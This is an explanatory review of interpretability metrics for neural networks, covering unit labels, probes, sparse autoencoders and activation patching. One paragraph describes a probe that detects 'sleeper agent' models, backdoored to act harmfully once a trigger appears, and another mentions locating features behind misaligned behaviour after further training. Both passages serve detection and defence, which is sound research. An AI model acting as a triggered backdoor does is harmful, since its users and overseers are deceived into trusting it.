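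An earlier study by Zimmermann and others used this test to compare nine image networks, but it cost about $12,000 and covered only 767 units. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar two images look. For each new image, the program subtracts the average similarity to the inactive set from the average similarity to the active set. If one image has similarities of 0.6 to the active set and 0.3 to the inactive set, and the other has 0.4 and 0.5, the differences are 0.3 and −0.1. The program chooses the first image and converts the gap between the differences into a probability that this choice is right. The unit's machine interpretability score is the average probability given to the correct choice over 20 such pairs.

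The machine scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the human scores for individual units and 0.98 for the averages of whole networks. Because the human scores contain random error, Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that no method could do much better than 0.82 for individual units. They also used the machine score to predict which units in two networks would be easiest and hardest, then tested those units on 236 people and found a correlation of 0.85. This is good evidence that the program can replace the participants in this task.

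They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The average for each network fell between 0.80 and 0.91, and units tended to be less interpretable in networks that classified images more accurately. A developer who chose networks by this score might therefore give up some accuracy.

But the task is fairly easy because the two new images come from the extremes of the unit's activity. A participant who thought the pet neuron responded to all animals would still correctly choose a dog over an empty beach. Oikarinen and colleagues classify the earlier human version as a close relative of AUC, a metric that failed their extra-labels test.

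Being able to predict a unit's activation also doesn't mean being able to predict or debug the network. Someone who knows that a unit will be active on a photograph of a dog may not know whether the network will classify the photograph correctly. A later version of the human test measured how well participants could predict the effect of covering part of an image, but still only the effect on an individual unit. A high correlation or interpretability score doesn't show whether explanations help with debugging. To test that, researchers could give two groups the same faulty network, provide only one group with the explanations, and compare how often each group finds the fault.

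### Errors by the raters

The mistakes people make when labeling images matter most when a concept is rare. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that paid online raters gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time on five units with clear concepts, such as "lizard". If 10 of 1,000 images show a lizard, a rater with that error rate would correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 129 others.

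Simple agreement between raters can hide this problem. If two raters with a 13% error rate made independent mistakes on those 1,000 images, they would agree on 77% of them. But two people who answered at random, saying "yes" as often as the raters did, would agree on 76%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, would be about 0.05.

Oikarinen and colleagues reduce the problem in two ways. They show raters more of the images that are likely to affect the correlation, then reweight the results so that this choice doesn't bias the score. They also combine the ratings with a prior probability that the concept is present. If that probability is 1%, two independent "yes" answers raise it to only 31%. These changes reduced the estimated cost of their main study from $108,000 to $720.

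In that study, Oikarinen and colleagues compared five methods of explaining units, using 100 units from each of two networks trained on ImageNet. The average correlations were low, from 0.12 to 0.19. A correlation of 0.19 means that the label accounts for less than 4% of the variation in a unit's activations. Rater error explains some of this, but when a model supplied the labels instead, the best method still averaged 0.24 on one network and 0.30 on the other. That method, Linear Explanations, fits concepts to the unit's whole range of activity. Two newer methods based on large language models averaged about 0.12, which Oikarinen and colleagues attribute partly to the methods' focus on the images that activate a unit most. Many published explanations may therefore describe little beyond a unit's highest activations.

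They also conclude that the automated scores are reliable, because human ratings put the methods in a similar order. The evidence for this is mixed. SigLIP, the model that supplied the automated labels, also helped choose the images for the raters and find the winning method's explanations. When they left SigLIP's estimates out of the combined ratings, the order was the same on one network. On the other, the method ranked fourth by the automated score came second, though only narrowly ahead of the third.

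### From responding to a concept to being used for it

Morcos and colleagues tested whether a network relies on its class-selective units by setting units' activations to zero, one unit at a time, and measuring how much the network's loss increased. If class selectivity indicated importance, removing the most selective units should have increased the loss the most.

Removing more selective units did not do more damage. In a network that recognised handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Nearly all of that negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. The results were similar for mutual information, which can also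 be high for units that carry information about several classes.

A reply the same year, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), argued that overall performance was the wrong measure. It reported that removing single units affected accuracy on particular classes. The experimenters also rotated the units' activations to obtain random directions for comparison, and found that the units were more specialised than the random directions. For overall accuracy, the difference between the two was small.

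This is a reasonable defence of studying single units, because gains and losses can cancel. If removing a unit lowers accuracy by ten percentage points on one class and raises it by five on each of two others of the same size, overall accuracy stays the same. But Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that in the reply's results, the class that lost accuracy was not always the one the unit was selective for. This weakens the case for using selectivity as a guide, since a developer who removed a "lizard" unit could make the network worse at recognising something else.

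Removing one unit at a time can also make a useful unit look unimportant when other units carry the same information. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports an experiment in which removing two units together sometimes did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. A small effect from removing one unit is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use it.

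Leavitt and Morcos tried to avoid this problem by changing how selective the units became during training. They added a term to the loss:

*L* = classification loss − α × average selectivity.

A negative α penalizes selectivity, so training produces less selective units, and a positive α does the opposite. In a network trained on a smaller version of ImageNet, reducing average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without the extra term. On CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity almost to zero lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting tried. The researchers also checked whether the networks had merely moved the selectivity from individual units to combinations of units, but it had fallen there too.

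These experiments show that an image classifier can work with units that are much less selective, but an ordinary classifier may still use the selective units it has. Like the remove-and-retrain test for saliency maps, the experiments involve newly trained networks, which may solve the task in a different way.

The results also concern selectivity for whole classes, and other kinds of selectivity may be more informative. Ukita (2018) found that removing units selective for edge orientation damaged image classification more than removing less selective units. In language networks, Dalvi and others (2019) found that units selective for linguistic features were more important than other units. But when Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) removed a well-known "sentiment neuron", the effects were unclear.

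A unit's importance can also change during training. According to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), class-selective neurons appear in the first few passes through the training data, and removing them then does more damage than removing them later. A unit's selectivity could therefore be a better clue to its history than to its present role. The index alone can't confirm this, because it depends only on the unit's activations at the time of measurement.

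### Describing a unit by its effect

A researcher can also describe a unit by what it does to the network's output. The metrics above grade a description of the function from the input to the unit's activation. An output-based description instead approximates the function

*z* → *g*(*z*, the other activations in the layer),

where *z* is the value the researcher gives the unit and *g* is the rest of the network. Gandelsman and others (2024) and Gur-Arieh and others (2025) have explained units in this way. In a language model, for instance, one could increase a neuron's activation and record which words become more likely. For the hypothetical legal neuron, the input description would be "legal text" and the output description "capital letters on defined terms".

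Oikarinen and colleagues say that the most significant limitation of NeuronEval may be that it leaves out descriptions of how a unit affects the network's output. An ideal explanation, they say, would cover both this effect and what activates the unit. They suggest that some of the same metrics could measure how well a unit's activation matches a concept in the text or image that a network generates. But the two could match without the unit causing the output, so they think it may be more important to measure how the output changes when someone changes the activation.

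The answer then depends on the size of the change and the layer's other activations, so a description that is correct for contracts may be wrong for emails.

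## Metrics for probes and learned features

A metric for single units can miss a concept that a network spreads over many neurons. Each neuron in a layer might match "legal text" poorly even though the layer's activations together separate contracts from recipes perfectly. Researchers who have a concept in mind can train a probe to detect it from all the activations. If they don't know which concepts to look for, they can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to extract features, then label them.

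### Testing a probe on random labels

To build a probe, a researcher runs the network on labelled inputs, records the activations *h* at one layer and trains a small classifier to predict each label from *h*. The network's weights stay fixed. A linear probe computes one score per label, *Wh* + *b*, and predicts the label with the highest score. An MLP probe adds a layer of nonlinear neurons, which lets it find more complicated patterns. The usual metric is accuracy on new inputs.

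A probe's high accuracy means that the activations contain enough information to predict the label, but the probe may have learned to work out the label from other information. For example, activations in a language model usually identify the current word, so a large probe could memorise which words are nouns even if the network had learned no grammar.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language network, to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can do well on the control task only by recognising words and memorising their tags. The metric is

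selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

This selectivity is a property of a probe and has nothing to do with the class selectivity of a unit. Their results for the first layer of ELMo, in percentage points, included:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
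| MLP with 10 hidden neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP probe was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one, but it was also far better at learning meaningless tags, so its higher accuracy is poor evidence that it found grammatical information the linear probe missed. Shrinking the hidden layer made the probe much more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity at the time, didn't reliably help.

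Measuring selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent a property best. Linear probes were 97.2% accurate on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but their selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's slightly higher accuracy may only mean that words are easier to identify there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but its random tag never changes, so the ideal model for the task only memorises each word's tag. The probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) was 74.48% accurate on random tags, 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe tested, but the paper's other experiments pointed to the opposite conclusion. So low selectivity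 is a reason to doubt a probe, but it doesn't prove that the probe memorised its answers.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A property takes more bits if reading it requires a more complicated probe, so the metric measures how easy the information is to extract. According to the paper, it also avoids the tuning that selective probes require.

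Researchers can also design a control around a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether copying a network's internal state from a written chain of reasoning into another run would succeed. Copying states from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could score well from a state's position alone. A control that ignored position couldn't have ruled out this shortcut, so the experimenters trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes' AUC was higher than the control probes' by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so the real probes must have used more than position.

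### Information the network doesn't use

A perfectly selective probe, like a neuron's match with a concept, does not show that the network uses the information. If a neuron were active exactly when the text is in French, a probe could identify French from it with 100% accuracy, even if all the neuron's outgoing weights were zero. Real networks may also carry information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A probe meant to detect a word's part of speech may instead detect how common the word is, which partly predicts its part of speech.

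Researchers can test for use by removing what the probe reads. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and others introduced in 2021, takes the probe's direction *w* and replaces *h* with

*h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*,

so that the probe's score no longer varies with the input. If the network then does worse at a task, the removed information probably contributed to it. But as Barez and colleagues point out, removal can damage other concepts, and, as when removing a single unit, unchanged performance may only mean that the network has another copy of the information.

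For some purposes, developers don't need to know whether the network uses the information a probe detects. In 2024 MacDiarmid and others built a probe for "sleeper agent" models, which behave normally until a trigger in the input sets off harmful behaviour. They asked a model questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", followed by "yes" or "no", and used the difference between the average activations for the two answers as the probe's direction. The probe distinguished triggered from normal inputs with an AUC above 99%, although the questions and answers used to build it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. MacDiarmid and others suggested that the activations for the two kinds of input were so far apart that many directions would have separated them. The probe could therefore work well as an alarm without showing much about the mechanism behind the harmful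 behaviour.

### Training and scoring a sparse autoencoder

An SAE is a separate network that researchers train on recorded activations from one place in the original network. Its encoder turns an activation list *x* into a much longer list of feature activations *z*, most of them zero, and its decoder uses *z* to reconstruct *x*:

*z* = max(0, *W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)

*x̂* = *W*_d *z* + *b*_d.

Each column of *W*_d is one feature's direction, so *x̂* is a sum of the active features' directions, weighted by their activations, plus a constant. Training minimises

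‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σⱼ *z*ⱼ.

The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises feature activations, with λ setting the balance. Developers usually fix the length of each direction at one, because otherwise training could make the penalty tiny by shrinking every *z*ⱼ and lengthening the directions to match. The penalty also pushes feature activations below their proper values, so newer designs often drop it. TopK SAEs, for example, keep only the *k* largest activations for each input.

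Nobody has a list of the features that a language model uses, so developers have mostly judged SAEs by how few features they activate and how well they reconstruct the model's activations. L0 is the average number of active features, meaning nonzero values in *z*. Unexplained variance is the average squared reconstruction error divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. If those averages are 10 and 50, the SAE leaves 20% of the variance unexplained.

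Loss recovered measures how much the errors matter to the network. Researchers replace *x* with *x̂* while the network runs and record its new loss, *H*\*. They compare it with the normal loss, *H*, and with the loss when they replace *x* with zeros, *H*₀:

loss recovered = (*H*\* − *H*₀) / (*H* − *H*₀).

Suppose the normal loss is 2.0, the loss with the reconstruction is 2.3 and the loss with zeros is 8.0. The score is (2.3 − 8.0)/(2.0 − 8.0) = 0.95, but the 0.3 rise in loss means that the probability the network gives to the correct next token falls by about 26% on (geometric) average. The score is high partly because setting a whole layer's activations to zero raises the loss so much. If researchers replaced the activations with their average instead, and this baseline had a loss of 4.0, the same SAE would score 0.85.

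Good scores on these metrics don't guarantee meaningful features. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical SAE with unlimited features, one for every possible list of activations. It would reconstruct the activations perfectly with an L0 of 1, but it would be no easier to understand than the original activations.

### Dead, split and absorbed features

A dead feature is never or almost never active. Barez and colleagues report that dead features can make up 10% to 50% of a poorly tuned SAE. They add nothing to L0 or the reconstruction, so neither metric shows how much of the SAE is unused. The automated interpretability test in SAEBench samples only features that aren't dead, so an SAE could score well on it even if half its features were dead.

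Feature splitting occurs when a larger SAE replaces one feature with several narrower ones. This can help, as when a feature for "bank" splits into one for investment banks and one for riverbanks. It can also break a useful general concept into features for individual words. Reconstruction usually improves in both cases, and narrow features are often easier to describe. Good reconstruction and description scores therefore don't show whether any single feature still covers the concept a developer cares about.

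In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one has taken over part of its role. Suppose a network represents "mammal" and "pig" as perpendicular directions *m* and *p*, each of length one, and its activations for the word "pig" are *m* + *p*. One SAE might have a feature for each direction. On "pig", both features would have activation 1, for an L0 of 2 and a penalty of 2. Another SAE might have a pig feature with direction (*m* + *p*)/√2 and activation √2, and a mammal feature that doesn't activate on pigs. Both SAEs would reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the second would have an L0 of 1 and a penalty of 1.41. Training therefore favours the second SAE, whose "mammal" feature represents "mammal except pig".

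In a real SAE, a feature for words starting with S might be active on 95% of such words but miss an arbitrary 5%, such as "short", because those words have their own features. The label "starts with S" would then be slightly too general, but researchers couldn't tell this from the inputs that activate the feature most. If a feature for dangerous requests had similar gaps, a developer who used it to detect them could miss a whole category.

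SAEBench measures absorption by training a probe for each first letter and treating the probe's direction as the correct one. It calculates the fraction of the SAE's activity along that direction that comes from features other than the letter's main features. If the main features contribute 1 and the absorbing features contribute 3, the absorption score is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. This works well for spelling, where the labels are certain, but a probe can be wrong about vaguer concepts.

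### Features that change with the random seed

If SAE features were the network's own building blocks, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find roughly the same ones. To test this, researchers can train two SAEs that differ only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They then match each feature in one SAE to the feature in the other whose direction has the highest cosine similarity, and count the pairs above a chosen cutoff. The result depends partly on that cutoff, and a cutoff of 0.7 accepts directions up to about 45 degrees apart.

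Paulo and Belrose found that different seeds can produce substantially different sets of features. Barez and colleagues, drawing on this work, say that often fewer than half of the features recur across seeds. Common features with clear meanings tend to be stable, while rare and context-specific ones vary much more. Groups of related features may also be more consistent than their individual members.

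A claim such as "the network has a feature for forged signatures" is seriously weakened if the feature appears under only one seed. The direction may still be useful, but its discovery depended partly on chance. Unstable features also complicate comparisons between SAE designs, because the difference between two designs may be smaller than the difference between two seeds. Few published comparisons have rigorously checked for this. In 2025 Heap and others reported that SAEs could find interpretable features even in transformers with random weights.

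### Whether reconstruction predicts usefulness

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because most work on SAEs had focused on reconstructing activations with fewer features. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with roughly 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features, on middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. Four of their eight metrics were loss recovered, absorption, automated interpretability and sparse probing, which tests how well a probe can detect a concept from one or a few features. The other four involved changing feature activations and measuring whether the effects stayed confined to the intended concept.

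Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biographies in which profession and gender are correlated, so it relies on both. Researchers set a small number of gender-related features, usually 20, to zero. If these features capture only gender, the classifier should then identify professions more accurately in a balanced set of biographies. In another test, RAVEL, researchers try to make the model treat Paris as a city in Japan while still answering that its residents speak French.

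Reconstruction did not reliably predict performance on the other metrics. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn concepts at several levels of detail at once, were slightly worse than the leading designs at reconstruction, but at typical L0 values they did best on five of the eight metrics, including absorption, RAVEL and spurious correlation removal. Increasing the number of features generally improved loss recovered and automated interpretability in every design, but it worsened absorption and, in most designs, spurious correlation removal. A developer who chose the SAE with the best reconstruction could therefore get features that were worse at isolating concepts.

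Reconstruction is still worth measuring. The original ReLU design described above recovered the least loss and did worse than every other design on four of the tests of concepts. Karvonen and colleagues call the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction necessary but not sufficient for judging an SAE. Matryoshka SAEs had an advantage on spurious correlation removal in Gemma but not in Pythia, so their rankings may not hold for other models. The tests also cover only concepts with reliable labels, which involve a small fraction of any SAE's features.

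### SAEs against simple baselines

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on two tasks, detection and steering. The researchers took 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, from published labels of SAE features, and had another language model write passages with and without each concept. For detection, a method had to give higher scores to passages that contained the concept. For steering, the researchers changed the model to make the concept appear in its answers. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 gets 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the whole score zero.

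| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |

SAE features chosen by their published labels did much worse at detection than difference in means, which subtracts the average activations without a concept from the average with it and uses the result as a direction. All the SAE features did far worse at steering than prompting and LoRA, a low-compute form of further training that adds a small number of weights.

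Poor labels explain much of the detection result. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels favoured individual words over abstract ideas. When they instead used labelled examples to choose a feature for each concept, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly. The linear probe was nearly the best detector and had one of the lowest steering scores. Detection accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a direction will steer the model. The model may still use the probe's direction, because steering can push activations outside their normal range, which could explain the low score.

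The word-count classifier reached a detection score of 0.914 by using regularities in the generated text, without access to Gemma's activations. A high detection score on this dataset is therefore weak evidence about what Gemma represents.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underestimated SAEs. They matched features to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", using a version of F1 adjusted for how common each tag was. They then discarded features that another metric predicted would steer poorly, and kept the 50 best matches. Steering with these features came close to LoRA but remained behind prompting. Features selected without the steering prediction also often produced the concept in their label. Testing whether steering produces the labelled concept is a useful check on the label because it doesn't depend only on which texts activated the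 feature.

This is good evidence that some SAE features steer well. But selecting the 50 best matches is easier than finding a good feature for every concept on a list fixed in advance, as AxBench required. The result also relied on labelled data, and part of the original appeal of SAEs was that they don't need labels.

### The case for SAEs as tools for discovery

Defenders of SAEs can reply that these benchmarks test SAEs on a task they weren't designed for. A probe or a difference in means requires someone to name the concept first. Barez and colleagues recommend such supervised methods when the target is known, and say researchers designed SAEs for exploratory discovery, where the question is which features exist. Wu and colleagues concede that their supervised alternatives need concepts in advance, and say the two approaches can complement each other.

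Learned features can help researchers compare two versions of a model. A developer may know that further training made a model misbehave but not what changed inside it. Wang and others (2026) used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find features that had become more active after further training, then intervened on them and identified some that were responsible for the misaligned behaviour. Batra and others (2026) used a similar comparison to find features that appeared when a language model learned to process images. Researchers could then remove or steer these features.

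In both cases the SAE supplied candidates and a later experiment tested them. Absorption and instability are less damaging for this purpose, since a feature that appears under only one seed can still lead to a real mechanism if the experiment confirms it. Missing features are a greater problem. No SAE is guaranteed to give a complete list, so a search can find nothing suspicious even when something is there. Neither AxBench nor SAEBench measures the relevant kind of success, which would be how many true causes researchers find per hour of work with an SAE compared with other methods.

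### From a labelled feature to a part of the network

Suppose feature *j* of an SAE has the label "legal text". If the label is accurate, the feature's activation *z*ⱼ is usually positive on legal text and zero elsewhere. But the SAE computes *z*ⱼ, and the original network runs the same without the SAE. The feature may not correspond to any neuron or attention head in that network.

The feature's direction *d*ⱼ does exist in the network's activations, as any direction does, and researchers can change the activations along it. One way to steer with an SAE is to set *z*ⱼ to a chosen value α, decode the result and add back the original reconstruction error. Because the decoder is linear, the activations become

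*x* + (α − *z*ⱼ) *d*ⱼ.

If adding this direction to the network's activations fills its answers with legal language, the experiment has shown that effect, but not which components normally write to the direction or whether later layers normally read it.

The network's weights can help with the first of these. If the SAE reads the output of an MLP block, that output is a constant plus the sum of each neuron's activation *a*ₙ multiplied by its outgoing weights *v*ₙ. With *e*ⱼ as the encoder's weights for feature *j*, the value that determines *z*ⱼ is therefore

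constant + Σₙ *a*ₙ (*e*ⱼ·*v*ₙ).

A neuron with activation 4 and *e*ⱼ·*v*ₙ = 0.1 contributes 0.4, and one with activation 1 and *e*ⱼ·*v*ₙ = 0.3 contributes 0.3. For an SAE on the residual stream, the sum also includes attention heads and MLP blocks from all earlier layers. Hundreds of components may each contribute a small share of the "legal text" feature, and the shares can change from one contract to the next. Many of these components may also contribute to features for formal letters or software licences, so the "legal text" label doesn't apply to any of them individually.

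## Metrics from switching components off or swapping their activity

Labels and probes describe a component's activity. To find out what the component contributes to a behaviour, researchers change its activation while the network runs and measure how the output changes. The intervention lasts only for that run and leaves the weights the same.

### What to put in place of an activation

An ablation replaces a component's activation with a value that lacks the information of interest. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its activation on another input.

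The replacement value determines which information the component loses. Consider a neuron whose activation is 5.4 on a sentence about two people and averages 5.0 over similar sentences. Zero ablation changes its activation by 5.4, but mean ablation changes it by only 0.4. Later layers might use the steady 5.0 to predict that a name comes next, and the extra 0.4 to choose the name. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, explain that mean and resample ablation delete information that varies across the chosen inputs and keep what is constant. They suggest zero ablation for researchers who want to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation for those who only want to study the choice between names.

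Each method has a drawback. An activation of zero has no special meaning, and it may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. The damage might then come from that unusual state, as with the classifier that had to judge "A and film". An average can be just as unnatural, since a neuron whose activation is always either 0 or 10 never has its average activation of 5. Resample ablation uses only values that occur, but they carry information about the other input, which can push the network towards a different answer. The result depends on which input supplies the value, so researchers usually average the results over several inputs.

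### Activation patching

Resample ablation is one form of activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the usual procedure in three runs:

1. Run the network on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
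3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but give one component its activation from the clean run.

If the third run moves the answer from Rome towards Paris, the component carries information that affects the choice between them. Repeating the third run for every component shows which ones carry this information.

Let the score be logit("Paris") − logit("Rome"). With invented numbers, it might be 5 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The patch has then recovered (1 + 3)/(5 + 3) = 0.5 of the difference. Barez and colleagues call the average of this value over many pairs of inputs counterfactual effect recovery. If *M* is the score, *x*₁ the corrupted input, *x*₂ the clean one and *S* the component, it is

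recovery = average of [*M*(*x*₁ with *S* from *x*₂) − *M*(*x*₁)] / [*M*(*x*₂) − *M*(*x*₁)].

A recovery of 1 means the patch restored the whole difference, and 0 means it had no effect. But the value can fall outside this range because some components lower the score for the right answer. In the Paris example, if a patch restores a component that raises the score but not another that normally lowers it, the score could rise to 6, a recovery of 9/8. Restoring only the component that lowers the score could bring it down to −4, a recovery of −1/8.

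Small denominators can have a much larger effect. If the corrupted and clean scores are 1.0 and 1.1 and the patched score is 2.0, the recovery is 10. Averaging this pair's recovery with the earlier one gives 5.25, but dividing the average change from patching by the average difference between clean and corrupted scores gives 0.62. The result therefore depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Barez and colleagues mention a recent alternative that always stays between 0 and 1.

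Researchers can also patch in the other direction, copying a corrupted activation into the clean run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that the two directions are not symmetric. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while the reverse tests whether it is necessary to maintain the behaviour. If the network needs two heads together to answer "Paris", corrupting either head in the clean run destroys the answer, but restoring only one in the corrupted run does nothing, so a researcher who patched only from clean to corrupted would miss both heads.

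### Following the connections

Patching a component changes the input of everything that uses its output. Path patching changes only what one chosen component receives from another. For example, a small transformer may complete the sequence A B C A B with C by using two attention heads. A head in an early layer writes information about each token into the next position, so the position of C contains information about the B before it. A later induction head uses that information to find C and copy it. Patching only the connection between these heads tests whether the induction head depends on the early one.

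A network has far more connections than components. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, with more than 11,000 connections between them. A 2023 method called ACDC automates the search for the connections that matter. It starts at the output and works backwards, patching one connection at a time and removing it if the score changes by less than a threshold. This requires a separate run for each connection.

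Attribution patching is a shortcut that estimates all the effects at once from a gradient. For a connection that carries activation *h*, the estimated effect is

(∂*M*/∂*h*) · (*h*_clean − *h*_corrupted).

Two forward runs supply the activations and one backward pass supplies every gradient, so the cost hardly depends on the number of connections.

The estimate assumes that the score changes in a straight line between the two activations, which it often doesn't. Suppose *M* = min(1, *h*), with *h* = 3 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. The true effect is 1, but the gradient at *h* = 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. EAP-IG, a variant from 2024, averages the gradient between the two activations, as integrated gradients does for inputs. Here the average gradient is ⅓, and ⅓ × 3 gives the correct effect. Researchers can patch the connections with the highest estimates to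 confirm them, but they may never test a connection whose estimate was wrongly zero.

### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Three further metrics summarise what an ablation does to a behaviour. Barez and colleagues define them as follows, using the average score *M* over the behaviour's inputs:

necessity = 1 − *M*(component ablated) / *M*(intact)

sufficiency = *M*(everything except the component ablated) / *M*(intact)

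specificity = |drop in the target behaviour's score| / sum of |drops| over the target and control behaviours.

Suppose a network scores 0.80 on a behaviour. Its score is 0.20 with a certain component ablated and 0.40 with only that component intact. Ablating the component also lowers the scores on two control behaviours by 0.30 and 0.10. Then

necessity = 1 − 0.20/0.80 = 0.75

sufficiency = 0.40/0.80 = 0.50

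specificity = 0.60/(0.60 + 0.30 + 0.10) = 0.60.

Ablating the component lowers the network's score by three quarters, and the component alone can produce half of the original score. These fractions add up to 1.25, so they can't be shares of a single total. The component might produce part of the score alone and part together with other components, in which case ablating it removes both parts.

The values also depend on the score a network with no relevant ability would get. If each question has five possible answers, guessing scores 0.20. In that case the ablation would have destroyed the behaviour completely, even though necessity is only 0.75. Sufficiency would be overstated, because half of the remaining 0.40 could come from guessing.

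Specificity depends on the choice of control behaviours. If the researcher added a third control behaviour and the score on it fell by 0.50, specificity would drop from 0.60 to 0.40 without any change in the component. With no controls, specificity would be 1. A developer who wants to remove a harmful ability should therefore include controls for the abilities the model needs to keep.

Barez and colleagues recommend comparing a circuit's necessity and sufficiency scores with those of random sets of components of the same size. They also report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60% to 80% of the variance in a behaviour.

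### Two heads that can replace each other

Necessity can be badly misleading when a network has a spare. In this invented example, either of two attention heads can supply the answer:

| Heads ablated | Score | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | – |
| A | 0.80 | 0 |
| B | 0.80 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.08 | 0.90 |

Someone who ablated one head at a time would conclude that neither head contributes anything. A sufficiency test would suggest the opposite, since the network still scores 0.80 when either head is left on without the other.

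Two different arrangements could produce this table. Both heads might always write the answer, while a later step limits their combined effect. Or head A might normally write it alone, with head B writing it only when A's contribution is missing. To distinguish them, researchers can measure a head's direct effect, which is how much its output adds to the answer's logit while everything else stays fixed. In the first arrangement both heads have a direct effect, but in the second only A does. An ordinary ablation instead measures the total effect, which includes the resulting changes in all later components.

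In the second arrangement, A is "not necessary" because B makes the network robust to losing it, but A still produces the answer in normal use. Automated searches have the same difficulty. If ACDC tests A first, it discards A and then has to keep B. Barez and colleagues list this sensitivity to pruning order as a limitation of ACDC.

Ablating heads in pairs would reveal redundancy between them. A researcher could test all 10,296 pairs in GPT-2 Small, but a behaviour could have more than one backup head, and the model has nearly half a million groups of three. Larger models have many more heads, so they have even more combinations to test.

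### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and others found real cases of this in 2022, when they studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the right answer is "Mary". Their circuit for this task, known as indirect object identification, includes "name mover" heads that copy the name to the output. When they ablated these heads, other heads, which they called backup heads, took over part of the job. They suspected that the cause was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so rewards the network for having backups.

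McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a language model with 7 billion weights that was trained without dropout. Dropout therefore can't be the only cause of compensation, though it may have contributed in GPT-2. The researchers used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and compared each layer's direct effect on the model's top answer with the effect of ablating that layer. Without compensation, ablation should do at least as much damage as removing the direct effect alone, since it may also disrupt later layers, but for most prompts and layers it did less.

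Later layers were compensating for the ablated one. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads. MLP blocks in late layers also contributed to the recovery. They normally lower the logit of the most likely answer, but they lowered it less when earlier attention layers no longer raised it. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer that adds 2.0 to the answer's logit would therefore appear to add only about 0.6 in an ablation test.

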